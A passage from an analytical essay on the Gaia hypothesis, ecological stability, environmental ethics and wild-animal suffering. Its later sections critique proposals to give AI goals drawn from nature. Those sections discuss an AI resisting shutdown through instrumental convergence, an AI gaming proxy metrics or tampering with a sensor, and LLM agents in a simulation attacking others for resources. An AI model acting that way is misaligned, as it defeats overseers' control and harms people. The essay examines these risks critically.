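|---|---|---|---|
| Planets habitable throughout at least one run | About 77,000 | 1,450 | 8,710 |
| Chance that a planet that succeeded once would succeed again | 1.45% | 100% | 39% |

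The 8,710 planets succeeded in about 17 of their 100 runs on average, and more than half succeeded in fewer than 10. Only one planet succeeded every time. The 39% is more relevant to the Earth, which has had only one run. It is higher than the average because a planet that succeeds on its first run probably has better feedbacks than most. Tyrrell concludes that the Earth's success was not inevitable, and that its initial prospects could even have been poor.

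The Earth scientist Dave Waltham told Eos, a science news magazine, that a model with both luck and stability in it was bound to give results that neither could produce alone. He added that Daisyworld is nearly circular in the same way, and that both models show only that an idea can work in principle. His assessment seems right. Tyrrell tried 37 variations, including one in which planets had a built-in bias toward stability, and the results always fell between those for luck alone and feedbacks alone. But the overall success rate varied greatly, so 39% is not a sound estimate of the Earth's own chances. Noah Planavsky of Yale was more enthusiastic and told Eos that scientists had hardly tried to think about the role of chance. Tyrrell's simulation does make it harder to argue that only a strong thermostat could explain a long habitable history.

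The simulation cannot show whether life was part of that thermostat, because *f*(*T*) combines the effects of organisms with those of rocks, ice and clouds. Life could also cause some of the shocks. Tyrrell's examples include ice ages that followed the arrival of oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the spread of the first forests.

### An Earth without life

The weathering of rocks can regulate the Earth's temperature even without life. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rocks, and rivers carry the products to the sea, where they form carbonate minerals. Plate movement carries some of the carbonate underground, and volcanoes eventually return the carbon dioxide to the air. Weathering speeds up when the planet warms and so removes more carbon dioxide. When the planet cools, weathering slows and the gas builds up again.

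*A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this would have been enough. The model links the core, mantle, crust, ocean and atmosphere of a lifeless Earth and simulates them over 4.5 billion years. After an early period of adjustment, the average temperature stayed between 12 and 24 °C, even though the Sun brightened from about 70% of its present output. At the end, the model matched 17 of 19 measured properties of the pre-industrial Earth and came close on the other two, which concern ocean chemistry.

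That is less impressive than it sounds, because Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues had adjusted the model to end up like the present Earth. The final temperature is therefore not a test. What they did not build in was mild temperatures along the way, and this is the more significant result. It depends on several assumptions:

- **Plate movement.** Plates recycle carbon throughout the Earth's history, although geologists disagree about when they began to move as they do now.
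- **Weathering.** Rocks weather at rates based on the pre-industrial Earth, where plants and soil microbes speed up the process. Estimates of how much they speed it up differ by nearly a factor of 100, and there is nowhere on Earth without life to compare.
- **Clouds.** The researchers adjusted the clouds until the final temperature was right. This left clouds over only 8% of the planet, compared with about 67% in reality.
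- **Ocean chemistry.** Carbonate minerals form readily without shell-building organisms. Ancient rocks suggest that this is possible, but it is much slower in the laboratory.

The weathering assumption is the most awkward, because it puts an effect of life into a model of a lifeless Earth. But removing that effect would not necessarily freeze the planet. If rocks weathered more slowly, carbon dioxide would build up until the extra warmth brought weathering back to its earlier rate, leaving the planet warmer. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues cite earlier studies that suggest this, and others in which plants make a global glaciation more likely by removing carbon dioxide faster.

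Their lifeless Earth was also several degrees cooler in its early history than some evidence from ancient rocks suggests. Methane from microbes could explain the difference. If so, life made the young Earth warmer, but the planet would have had liquid water without it.

This undermines Lovelock and Margulis's inference that life must have sensed the danger of freezing and counteracted it. A cycle of rock and carbon dioxide could have prevented the freeze without sensing anything, though the model doesn't show that it did. Some field studies suggest that weathering depends heavily on how fast fresh rock reaches the surface, as well as on temperature. Tyrrell also points to the climate's recovery from a sudden warming about 56 million years ago. Some researchers attribute that recovery to the burial of organic carbon rather than to the weathering of silicate rock. Since organisms produce organic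 carbon, life may have contributed more to that recovery than the lifeless model suggests.

### Tyrrell and the defenders of Gaia

Tyrrell had already made a broader case in a 2013 book, *On Gaia*. He accepts that organisms have greatly changed the Earth, but denies that conditions are especially good for life or have been especially stable. As an example of poor conditions, Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues mention that plankton strip so many nutrients from the surface of the sea that large areas become biological deserts. Tyrrell prefers the view that life and its surroundings have simply influenced each other, with no guarantee that the result would be habitable.

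One reviewer, David Moody, reasonably objected that Tyrrell had set an unrealistically high standard, because Lovelock described a tendency and not a perfect system. Neither an ice age nor a barren patch of ocean proves that there is no regulation. But a tendency has to be strong enough to affect what happens, and its defenders have to say how large the effect is. It is easy to accept that life sometimes stabilizes the climate and sometimes destabilizes it.

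Moody also thought Tyrrell argued more like a prosecutor than an impartial observer. Tyrrell worried that belief in a self-regulating Earth would make people complacent about damaging it, but replied that the chapter on this came after the scientific assessment and had not influenced it. The worry is sensible, but it isn't evidence for or against the Gaia hypothesis.

Another reviewer, David Wilkinson, argued that mutual influence is part of Gaia rather than an alternative to it. In his view, the Earth works in an effectively Gaian way, whether by luck or as a natural result of how life interacts with its surroundings. That is a fair point if the question is only whether the Earth now has feedbacks that keep it habitable, since feedbacks that arose by luck work as well as any others. It does not help answer what biospheres tend toward, because if the Earth's feedbacks are a matter of luck,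 another living planet might just as easily have had feedbacks that destroyed its life.

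## Whether what ecosystems tend toward is worth promoting

Even if the biosphere does tend to stay habitable, and not just by luck, it would not follow that anyone ought to help it. In the 18th century, the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality slip from claims about what *is* to claims about what *ought* to be without explaining the change. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng illustrates this gap with a bridge in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). Engineers can establish that the bridge would be sound and what it would cost, but whether to build it also depends on whether it is worth the money.

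The argument for helping nature along has a similar gap:

1. Ecosystems tend toward some condition.
2. Whatever ecosystems tend toward is good.
3. People should therefore promote that condition.

Biologists can provide evidence that ecosystems tend toward a particular condition, but not that the condition is worth promoting because ecosystems tend toward it. The second claim also looks false as a general rule, since natural selection can drive a population to extinction, as it did in Parvinen and Dieckmann's models. Anyone who still thinks the condition is worth promoting has to explain what is good about it.

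### The land ethic

Aldo Leopold (1949), an American forester and ecologist, wanted each person to stop acting as a conqueror of the land and become a "plain member and citizen" of its community, in which he included soils and waters as well as plants and animals. He held that an action is right when it helps to protect "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it does the opposite. Philosophers call this view ecocentric because it gives whole ecosystems a moral claim on people.

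The philosopher J. Baird Callicott tried to justify the rule without ignoring Hume. In *The Land Ethic*, he starts from Leopold's remark that an ethic is "a limitation on freedom of action in the struggle for existence". He connects this with Darwin's account of morality, in which early humans survived better in groups whose members cared about one another. People therefore evolved to feel loyalty toward whatever they see as their community, and over time have extended it from the family to the tribe, the nation and humanity. If ecology shows that we also belong to a community with soils, plants and animals, the same feelings should extend to them.

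This is a respectable way across Hume's gap between facts and values, because the feelings supply the missing premise. Someone who cares about their relatives has a new reason to help a stranger once they learn that the stranger is a cousin. But the argument works only for people who have the feelings, and only if an ecosystem is the right kind of community. *Duties to Ecosystems* (Rolston, 1987) reports that the philosopher John Passmore thought it was not, because bacteria and people do not recognize obligations to each other. That objection proves too much, since it would also exclude babies, who do not recognize obligations either.

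Critics also fear that the land ethic would sacrifice individuals to the community. Ecologists sometimes recommend culling deer to protect a forest, and people damage forests far more than deer do, so the same reasoning could seem to justify culling people. Callicott answers that the land ethic adds to older duties without replacing them, and that duties to closer communities usually come first. Rolston similarly thinks it may be right to let deer in Montana starve in a hard winter, but monstrous to let people starve in a drought. These limits avoid that conclusion, but they also mean that Leopold's rule cannot settle a conflict between feeding people and saving a tropical forest, which Rolston calls unfinished business.

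Leopold may never have meant his famous rule to be read on its own. Budolfson warns against reading it that way in *Why the Standard Interpretation of Aldo Leopold's Land Ethic is Mistaken*, and Leopold accepted that people would go on altering and using the land.

"Stability" is the most awkward word in the rule, because ecosystems change even when people leave them alone. On the shores of Lake Michigan, grass stabilizes a new sand dune within a few years and dies out about a decade later. Pines then grow there for about a century before black oaks replace them. Someone who preserved the pines would be stopping the process that put them there. Callicott later reworded the rule to permit disturbances of a normal size and speed, which would allow oaks to replace the pines but would not allow someone to bulldoze the dune. The new wording is better, but it still needs a reason to think the normal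 pace of change is good.

### The goose and the golden eggs

Holmes Rolston avoids the problem of stability by valuing the process of change. He accepts that an ecosystem has no brain, genome or purpose, but thinks it has a "heading" toward more species and richer forms of life. Over geological time, the number of species has risen from zero to five million or more, and some of them have evolved sight, pleasure and thought. *Religion in Rolston's Environmental Ethics* quotes him calling the system that produces all this "fundamentally the most valuable phenomenon of all".

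Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, also disagrees with Callicott about where value comes from. For Callicott, people are the source of all value, although they can value a sequoia for its own sake. Rolston objects that the tree itself would then have no value in it. He thinks that trees had a good of their own before there were any people, because sunlight benefits a tree whether or not anyone is watching. He finds it barely coherent to agree that sunlight benefits the tree and then ask whether it is valuable *to* the tree. He thinks some facts about living things are already facts about value.

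Rolston is probably right that things can be good or bad for a tree. But fertilizer was good for the toxic cyanobacteria in Lake Constance, and nobody concludes that the surrounding towns should have kept polluting it. Rolston could reply that the good of cyanobacteria counts for something but other goods outweigh it. He would then need a way to weigh them, which biology does not provide. In *The land ethic at the turn of the millennium*, Rolston (2000) accepts that an ethic still has to blend values centred on people with those centred on other living things.

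It is also doubtful that ecosystems have a "heading". The number of species started at zero, so it could only rise at first, and mass extinctions have repeatedly reduced it. Cahen would call any upward trend a byproduct of what organisms do. Rolston's argument can survive this objection. He compares an ecosystem to a goose that lays golden eggs, and such a goose is worth keeping even if the eggs are a byproduct. He adds that it would be a mistake to value the goose *only* for its eggs. This is less convincing, because once we have counted the value of every species an ecosystem has produced and might still produce, it is hard to say what further value the ecosystem has.

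### The young that die

Ng defines an individual's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering, so on his view an ecosystem has no welfare apart from that of the animals in it. He points out that if animals of every species suffered enormously at the natural equilibrium, that equilibrium would be undesirable by any standard that counts their welfare.

Imagine a species of fish in which each pair leaves 1,000 eggs over its lifetime. If the population is stable, two of the young survive to breed on average, and the other 998 die first. Many real animals leave far more. Ng cites figures of 8,500 eggs per spawning for the American lobster and 2 million for a common scallop. Let *h* be the lifetime welfare of each survivor, and let *s* be the average net suffering of each of the others. The total welfare of the young is

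2*h* − 998*s*

which is negative unless *h* is more than 499 times *s*. Ng thinks that animals which fail to breed probably have bad lives, because most of them starve or end up as prey.

Natural selection does not correct this. In one of Ng's examples, each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth 2 and an early death counts as −1, the offspring's total welfare is 6 − 7 = −1. With five offspring and two survivors, it would be 4 − 3 = +1. But the first population triples every generation while the second doubles, so selection could favour the one with lower welfare. Ng adds that in a standard model of competing species, lower birth rates would not reduce the number of animals at equilibrium. The same number of adults would live, but fewer young would die.

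A ratio of 499 to 1 may not be decisive, because most of these lives are very short. If enjoyment and suffering are equally intense, *h* and *s* can be measured in time. The table shows how much net enjoyment each surviving fish would need over its life to make up for the suffering of the young that die.

| Each dying fish suffers for | If all the young can suffer | If one in ten can |
|---|---|---|
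| One minute | 8 hours | 50 minutes |
| One hour | 21 days | 2 days |
| One day | 1.4 years | 50 days |

The life of one reasonably contented adult could outweigh the deaths in the first row, but perhaps not those in the last row. We therefore can't conclude much from the number of deaths without knowing how long and how badly the young suffer.

In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), the philosopher Oscar Horta estimates how much young cod suffer in the Gulf of Maine. He assumes that a million adults each lay 2 million eggs a year, which overstates the number of eggs because it counts the males. He also assumes that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one-in-ten chance that young cod can feel anything, and that each suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. The expected total is about 6,300 years of suffering every year.

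That figure is shocking, but a million adults also live a total of a million years in that time. If adult cod can feel, about nine minutes of equally intense net enjoyment a day would be enough to balance it. Horta intended his assumptions to be extremely cautious, and in a later version he revised the estimates because he considered them too moderate. If each young fish suffered for an hour, the total would be about 2.3 million years, more than the adults live. Horta's conclusion that suffering vastly outweighs happiness in nature could be right, but it depends on durations that he had to guess.

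Ng also argued that because pleasure and pain both use energy, natural selection should produce them sparingly. In 1995 he believed he had proved that, under plausible conditions, total suffering would then exceed total enjoyment. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found a mistake in the proof. When more of the young fail, there are more animals to suffer, but motivating them through intense suffering also takes more energy, so each should suffer less. Either the increase in numbers or the decrease in suffering per animal can be the larger effect.

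Suppose the strength of a feeling is proportional to its cost raised to the power *a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. If *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, Groff and Ng's equations imply that

total enjoyment / total suffering = *n*<sup>(2*a* − 1)/(1 − *a*)</sup>

For the fish, *n* is 499. If *a* is ¾, enjoyment is about 249,000 times as great as suffering. If *a* is ½, they are equal, and if it is ¼, suffering is 63 times as great as enjoyment. Nobody knows what *a* is or whether feelings follow such a rule, and the results are so sensitive to *a* that there is good reason not to trust the model either way. Groff and Ng conclude that we cannot tell from evolutionary theory alone whether enjoyment or suffering predominates.

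It is also uncertain which animals can suffer. Many of the young die as eggs, before they could feel anything. Ng argues that only animals with flexible behaviour are conscious, and considers it debatable whether fish and insects qualify. If only birds and mammals do, the numbers are much less extreme, since a starling lays just four to six eggs at a time. But some philosophers think that even a painless early death is bad, because it deprives the animal of a good life it could have had. Horta notes that this would make the losses worse.

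### The worth of wildness

Rolston replies that Ng and Horta are judging nature at the wrong level. When a wolf kills an elk, the elk suffers but its species does not, and the surviving elk are harder to catch. The deaths of surplus young are bad for those individuals but allow the species to adapt when conditions change. Deer are also fast and alert partly because of predators, so it makes little sense to admire the deer while wishing away everything that made them that way.

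This explains why people admire wild animals, but it does not answer Horta, because a species cannot feel its own improvement. Horta asks what we would think if the victims were human. We would not leave people to starve to protect an ecosystem, and people already reshape nature for farming and conservation. He favors feeding and treating some wild animals now and researching larger interventions.

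His comparison is a strong argument against treating nature as untouchable, but a weaker one for any particular intervention, since deer that people feed through the winter may have more fawns, which then starve the following year. Ng favours extreme caution about disturbing the biosphere. Groff and Ng suggest doing more research and supporting conventional conservation in the meantime.

### Healthy lakes and broken ones

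Conservationists often avoid these arguments by appealing to an ecosystem's health or how well it functions, which sounds more factual. John Drake, an ecologist at the University of Georgia, rejects this in his Aeon essay *Can ecosystems malfunction?* He argues that natural selection shaped hearts to pump blood but did not shape the Amazon to absorb carbon, so the forest would not be malfunctioning if it started to release carbon.

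Drake thinks an ecosystem can malfunction once people have given it a purpose. A rock used as a paperweight has the function of holding down papers. Similarly, Drake writes, if people designate a wetland as a water filter, a loss of filtering is a genuine malfunction. By the same reasoning, a drained wetland that fails as a filter could still succeed as a wheat field. Drake, an environmentalist, thinks people would argue better for protecting nature if they admitted that the purposes are their own.

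The philosophers Nei Nunes-Neto, Alvaro Moreno and Charbel El-Hani have developed the best alternative, the organizational theory of ecological functions. In this theory, part of an ecosystem has a function if it meets three conditions:

- It directs the flow of matter or energy in a way that helps to maintain the ecosystem's organization.
- It depends on other parts that do the same.
- Together, these parts keep one another going.

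Plants take carbon from the air, animals eat the plants, and decomposers turn the remains of both into nutrients for more plants, so all three have functions. Bacteria that supply plants with nitrogen also have a function. Lightning supplies nitrogen too, but it has no function because nothing in the ecosystem maintains it. Fire can have a function where plants have traits that make them burn easily, because the plants then influence how often fires occur.

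This is a good reply to Drake because it gives a standard that doesn't depend on what people want. If the bacteria stop supplying nitrogen, they fail to do something the ecosystem needs to continue as it is. The difficulty is that this standard takes the ecosystem's current state as its reference point.

Turbid and clear lakes can both maintain themselves. A disease that kills a clear lake's underwater plants causes a malfunction, but so does a crew that removes the mud-stirring fish from a turbid lake to bring the plants back. Even if the turbid lake recovered faster from small disturbances, that would be no reason to cancel the restoration. The study of 902 lakes suggests that real lakes may not have two stable states, but even then people would have to decide how much phosphorus to let in.

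Supporters of the organizational theory largely accept this. A heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping, so they agree that judging whether an ecosystem works *well* requires a further standard, which has to come from ethics. *Function and normativity in social-ecological systems* (Nunes-Neto, Saborido and colleagues, 2016) also discusses systems that include people, such as farms, fisheries and cities. The need for a further standard is more obvious here, because a society that relied on slavery could also maintain itself. Some supporters suggest that the well-being of a system should include the well-being of its parts. That would rule out slavery, but only because slavery is bad for the people enslaved. In a lake, the well-being of one part can conflict with that of another, since what is good for the pike is often bad for the fish they eat.

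The theory can still be useful. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) argues that an account of function is adequate if it helps scientists understand a complex phenomenon. An account can meet that standard without giving any reason to prefer one lake over another.

### Lasting and going well

Sustainability means something continues, whereas flourishing means it goes well. A population can last for a million years even though nearly all its young starve, or thrive briefly on plentiful food and then crash. The main positions differ in whether they can supply sustainability or flourishing as a goal.

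| Position | What should continue | What counts as going well |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence as the goal | Life of any kind | Nothing except lasting |
| Organizational theory | Whatever organization the ecosystem has now | No answer without a further ethical standard |
| Leopold and Callicott | The biotic community | Integrity and beauty |
| Rolston | The system that produces species | New and richer forms of life |
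| Ng and Horta | Nothing for its own sake | More enjoyment and less suffering |

Ng and Horta have the clearest account of flourishing, but their account doesn't guarantee that wild nature should continue. Groff and Ng mention that some writers think animal suffering could justify destroying habitats. That conclusion would be reckless while nobody knows whether suffering outweighs enjoyment, but a view that counts only feelings cannot rule it out in principle.

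Leopold's rule is appealing partly because it covers both sustainability and flourishing. Stability means lasting, and ecologists can measure it once they have chosen a variable. Beauty is a human judgement, and integrity largely is too, since someone has to decide which species belong in a place and which period of its history to restore.

People can also start from their own purposes and seek an ecosystem that both serves those purposes and lasts. A town that wants a clear lake to swim in can also want it to stay clear. Planetary boundaries extend similar reasoning to the whole Earth, as limits on how far people disturb the conditions their societies depend on. In each case, people have to choose first what to sustain.

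## Proposals to take an AI's goal from nature itself

Some writers on AI hope to avoid that choice, or at least narrow it, by finding something in nature that an AI could protect or increase. They have suggested the number of living things, the flow of energy, survival and the capacity to act. One way to test each suggestion is to ask what a very capable AI would do if it pursued it as a goal as hard as it could.

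### Avoiding harm to the biosphere

Korecki's main argument for Biospheric AI starts from human welfare:

1. AI should not harm humans.
2. Harming the biosphere harms humans, because they depend on it for oxygen, water and food.
3. AI should therefore not harm the biosphere.

*AI Needs Biospheric Ethics*, a conference submission from 2025, makes the same argument in almost the same words.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is true only of some harms. Draining a malarial swamp, for example, destroys a habitat but saves lives. The argument also gives AI the goal of protecting the biosphere for people's sake, which isn't a goal taken from nature.

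Korecki acknowledges that this argument is centred on humans, and adds a second that need not be. If the biosphere has moral rights, harming it is wrong whatever the effect on people. Korecki recognises that an AI following this second argument might kill people to stop them from damaging the biosphere, and suggests in reply that humans are part of the biosphere, so a ban on harming it protects them too. But Korecki also says that death need not harm the biosphere, since organisms constantly kill one another for food. By that standard, an AI could kill a great many people without harming the biosphere. Only the first argument rules this out, because it assumes that AI should not harm humans.

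Both arguments need a definition of harm. Korecki defines it as a significant reduction in either the biosphere's "future possibilities of becoming" or, more simply, the number of living beings it can support.

The simpler definition gives the wrong answer for lakes. Fertilizer usually lets a lake support more living things, most of them algae and bacteria. So the definition would count the clean-up of Lake Constance as harm, but not the pollution. Korecki lists pollution as an obvious example of harm, so this can't be the intended result.

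An AI that tried to *raise* the number of living beings would do best with microbes. A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. A one-kilogram pike weighs as much as a million billion bacteria, so for this goal it would be a waste of material.

The other definition is vaguer but more promising, because it explains why extinction is worse than the death of one animal. When a pike dies, other pike can still breed, but extinction rules out every future that included the species. The difficulty is how to count futures. If we count the combinations of species that a lake could contain, *n* species give 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so any extinction halves the number, whether the lake loses its top predator or one of its many kinds of algae. An AI could make up for either loss by engineering one new microbe, which would double the number again. To avoid these results, someone has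 to decide which possibilities matter.

Korecki would like AI to promote the flourishing of the whole biosphere but settles for having it avoid harm, because harm is easier to recognize. That is sensible in clear cases such as deforestation, but in less clear cases, people who disagree about whether a lake is flourishing will also disagree about whether someone has harmed it.

### Goodhart's law

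Counting living beings fails because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A poisoned lake will often have fewer organisms, so a count of them can be a useful warning sign as long as nobody is trying to raise it. An AI trying to raise the count will look for ways to do so that have nothing to do with the health of the lake.

Suppose an AI chooses among many options. Let *V* be an option's real value and *P* its score on a proxy, with

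*P* = *V* + *E*

where *E* is the proxy's error. By choosing the option with the highest *P*, the AI selects for error as well as for value.

Sometimes the damage is mild. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow the same bell curve, the option with the highest *P* among 1,000 will have a real value about 2.3 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.2 for the best option. The AI does worse than it could have, but still much better than by choosing at random.

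The damage is far greater if a few options have enormous errors. Suppose one option in a thousand replaces fish with bacteria. An AI that considers ten options has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. An AI that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one, and will choose it because no real improvement to the lake could score as high. So a proxy can work well for years with a weak AI and then fail with a strong one.

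### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Both names are pseudonyms, and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* identifies "Beff Jezos" as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

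1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life, intelligence and markets are all results of this tendency.
3. People should therefore follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilization to grow and capture more energy.

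Jezos and bayeslord describe a direction for civilization rather than a goal for one AI system. But they expect non-biological minds to carry civilization to the stars, and they say e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life. An AI that shared their goal would have no special reason to preserve animals or people.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* first says that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy, then that civilization should turn it into utility, which the text never defines. England's physics is about producing entropy and gives no reason to pursue utility.

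The physics is also weaker than the argument needs, as *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains in detail. England's equation compares how likely a system is to end up in one of two states. A state is more likely if

- it is closer to thermal equilibrium
- the process that leads to it is easier to reverse, apart from the effect of the heat produced
- more energy turns into heat on the way there
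- the amount of heat varies less from one route to another.

States that dissipate more energy are therefore more likely only if everything else is equal, which it rarely is. The essay gives the example of a tree and its soil, sealed off so that only light and heat can get through. If the tree dies, the bare soil still turns the sunlight into heat, so the tree's dissipation gives no reason to expect it to survive. Likewise, Mercury has no life but dissipates roughly as much energy as the Earth does. It is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, and receives between about 0.7 and 1.5 times as much sunlight in total.

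An AI that pursued entropy directly would have even less use for life, because black holes produce far more entropy than any living thing. The essay compares feeding a mass of nutrients to bacteria with dropping it into a black hole formed from a star. The black hole always produces so much more entropy that the bacteria's contribution would be negligible.

Supporters of e/acc could fairly answer that they want intelligence and growth, and that entropy is only a side effect. That is reasonable, but it means they chose these goals because they value them, not because physics dictates them. Urging people to follow the universe's tendency toward entropy only makes sense if they can resist it, in which case they need a reason not to.

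Some fear that AI might fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. Jezos and bayeslord think such "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, because consciousness gives an evolutionary advantage. This might be true, but they offer no evidence for it, and a great deal depends on it. Plants are apparently not conscious, yet they capture most of the energy that supports life on land.

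They also appeal to natural selection to defend free markets. According to Fisher's theorem, the more fitness varies within a population, the faster selection raises average fitness, so they want societies to allow as much variety as possible. That is a good argument for experimentation, but it doesn't show that the experiments will end well, since selection drove whole populations extinct in Parvinen and Dieckmann's models.

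Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, share the belief that growth in complexity is a physical imperative, but they worry about the Earth's capacity to get rid of heat. They write the total rate at which civilization produces heat as

total = present rate − waste that AI eliminates + heat from running AI

and argue that the total has to stay below a limit. In one of their examples, each joule spent on computing saves ten joules elsewhere, for instance by finding better routes for ships. They count this as a success. But if greater dissipation were the goal, saving those ten joules would be a failure. Zhu and Zhu want less waste heat because they want civilization to survive, and that aim does not come from thermodynamics.

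### Survival and the capacity to act

Jamie Freestone argues in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that living things have only one goal, which is to keep themselves going. He is responding to the idea of instrumental convergence, developed by the AI theorists Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. They argue that an AI with almost any goal will also try to survive, because it can't pursue that goal once it is switched off. Freestone thinks they have this backwards. In his view, survival comes first because anything that fails to keep itself going disappears, and other goals persist only if they contribute to survival.

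If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, a capable AI might resist being switched off even if nothing in its history had rewarded survival. Freestone, by contrast, thinks people are safe from a rogue AI as long as its tasks are unconnected to its own survival and reproduction.

Freestone is right that an AI has to exist in order to do anything, but that doesn't make survival its purpose. A novelist has to breathe to finish a book, but doesn't write the book in order to breathe. An AI may also survive because it manages calendars well, if its owners keep the programs they find useful and delete the rest. Its survival would then depend on its goal of managing calendars, and it would not need to have survival as a goal.

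Freestone does not propose survival as a target for AI, and it would be a terrible one. An AI meant to ensure the survival of life in any form could bury hardy microbes deep underground and ignore everything else. If the target were the AI's own survival, anyone able to switch it off would be a threat. Freestone concludes that an AI more capable than people would "obviously kill us" and that nobody should build one.

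In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents that ran on language models in a simulated world. The agents used up energy as they lived and died when it reached zero. They could gather resources, share them, reproduce or attack one another. Masumori and Ikegami did not program them to survive. When resources were plentiful, the agents shared and reproduced. When resources were extremely scarce, agents running on several models killed others for their resources, with attack rates of over 80% in some cases. The models were presumably trained on many human stories about survival, so the agents may have been imitating those stories. If so, this is weak evidence for a survival instinct, but it is still a good reason not to give an AI survival as a goal.

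A related suggestion is that AI should maximize society's capacity to act, because this is what evolution has always favoured. The claim about evolution is false, because selection removes abilities that hinder survival and reproduction more than they help. Tapeworms descend from animals that had a gut, and lost it after they began to live inside other animals' intestines. Many cave fish have lost their sight.

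The suggestion has some appeal as a goal, since people generally want to be able to do more. But an AI that pursued it hard would hoard energy and machines and try to stop anyone from using them up, because every use leaves less capacity for later. It would also have to decide whose capacity counts, since a dictator who commands a whole country may be able to act faster and on a larger scale than a parliament.

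### Which equilibrium to restore

Equilibrium looks safer than these quantities because it doesn't require endless growth. Korecki mentions the biosphere's supposed striving for equilibrium only to warn that using AI to improve one species' chances of survival may reduce another's and upset the balance between them. Korecki thinks people understand the biosphere too poorly at present to let AI optimize it.

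Anyone who wanted an AI to restore equilibrium would have to choose which one. An AI in charge of Lake Constance could aim for the lake's condition before the pollution, at the height of the pollution or after the clean-up. The *Daphnia* of the 1980s were well adapted to the polluted lake, and a polluted lake can be stable, so neither adaptation nor stability would determine which condition to choose.

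The AI would also need to know how much change to allow. If it held every population at today's level, it would have to stop fish numbers from varying from year to year. But a rule that allowed any slow enough change would let all fish gradually die out.

The biologist Michael Levin argues in *Short thoughts on AI alignment* that there is no single set of human values for AI to match, because human societies disagree about what a good life is. This disagreement is one of Korecki's reasons for looking beyond humans, but Levin thinks values at the scale of ecosystems have the same problem, so people will have to choose which values to use and should be open about their choice.

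### Dependence on the biosphere

Korecki also suggests building an AI with a body that works only while certain natural cycles continue, and that decomposes at the end of its life. Such an AI would have no incentive to destroy the biosphere and some incentive to protect it, so engineers might not have to write down a goal for the biosphere.

People already depend on the biosphere, and that has not stopped them from damaging it. Dependence gives an AI a reason to protect only what it depends on. If its body ran on wood, it might replace an old forest with a plantation of fast-growing trees. It would also have a reason to find another source of power, and then it would no longer need the trees.

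The simulated agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) are more directly connected. Each agent must keep its energy from falling too low, and the researchers can link its internal state to its partner's, so that a hungry partner affects the agent too. In one setting, the partner is trapped in part of a grid. In another, both agents can move, but an accident occasionally leaves one unable to move until the other feeds it.

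A link like this gives an agent a reason to help even when it needs nothing from its partner. The link would be harder to build for a lake, because an agent's hunger is already a number in a program, but somebody would have to decide which condition of a lake counts as hunger.

### Limits and several aims at once

Imagining an AI that maximizes each of these quantities may seem unfair to the proposals. Korecki wants AI to balance many objectives, and would mostly use it to learn about nature, for example by decoding whale calls, or to represent ecosystems in court. Jezos and bayeslord distrust central planners with simple models of society, so they would be unlikely to want one AI to maximize one number. These quantities might work better as limits, or as one aim among several.

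This is a serious objection, because such a limit does prevent some of the worst outcomes. An AI that only has to avoid reducing the number of living beings has no reason to turn pike into bacteria. But the limit still has to be on the right quantity. A limit on the number of living beings would let a timber company's AI clear a forest, provided it left enough rotting wood to feed the bacteria. It would also forbid people from cleaning up a lake if that left fewer algae. An AI with some other goal will tend to look for whatever its limits don't rule out, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

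Having several aims creates a need for weights. Suppose an AI scores a lake by

*aF* + *bW*

where *F* is the number of fish and *W* is the clarity of the water. If clearer water means fewer fish, its decision depends on *a* and *b*. Ecologists can estimate how many fish the lake would lose for each extra metre of clear water, but they can't discover from the lake whether the exchange is worth it.

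### Targets that have an upper limit

A more modest idea is to copy the form of natural regulation without looking for nature's goals. Human bodies, for example, keep their temperature near 37 °C, and straying too far in either direction is harmful. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas (2024) argues that AI safety research has neglected this sort of goal, and built eight simple test environments around it and related ideas, such as sharing resources and harvesting them sustainably.

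The difference is easy to see in the scores. If an AI's score is the amount *x* of something, more is always better. If the AI has a setpoint *s*, its score might be

−(*x* − *s*)²

With a setpoint of 100, an agent scores 0 at 100 and −100 at 90 or 110. Once it reaches the setpoint, it has no reason to acquire more, because any excess lowers its score.

A setpoint does not make a powerful AI safe by itself. If *x* fluctuates, the average penalty is

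(*m* − *s*)² + *v*

where *m* is the average level of *x* and *v* is its variance. When the average is exactly right, the AI can still improve its score by reducing the variance. An AI that kept a lake's temperature at a setpoint might put a roof over the lake, and then keep swimmers out because their bodies warm the water. An acceptable range is better than a single point, because the AI has nothing to gain from changes within the range. But it could still go to great lengths to make a departure from the range slightly less likely.

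The model for this kind of goal is the organism, not the ecosystem. Natural selection shaped the mechanisms that control body temperature because they kept animals alive, so the setpoint serves the animal. Daisyworld regulates its temperature without a stored setpoint, and a lake has no target level of phosphorus.

Lillo (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Care About the World?*, proposes a setpoint of sorts outside the AI. An agent's welfare would depend mainly on some condition of the world that outsiders monitor and can audit, rather than on the agent's own comfort. For a lake, this could be the phosphorus level, which people would have to choose. Without audits, an AI could get a perfect score by tampering with the sensor.

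### Testing language models with setpoints

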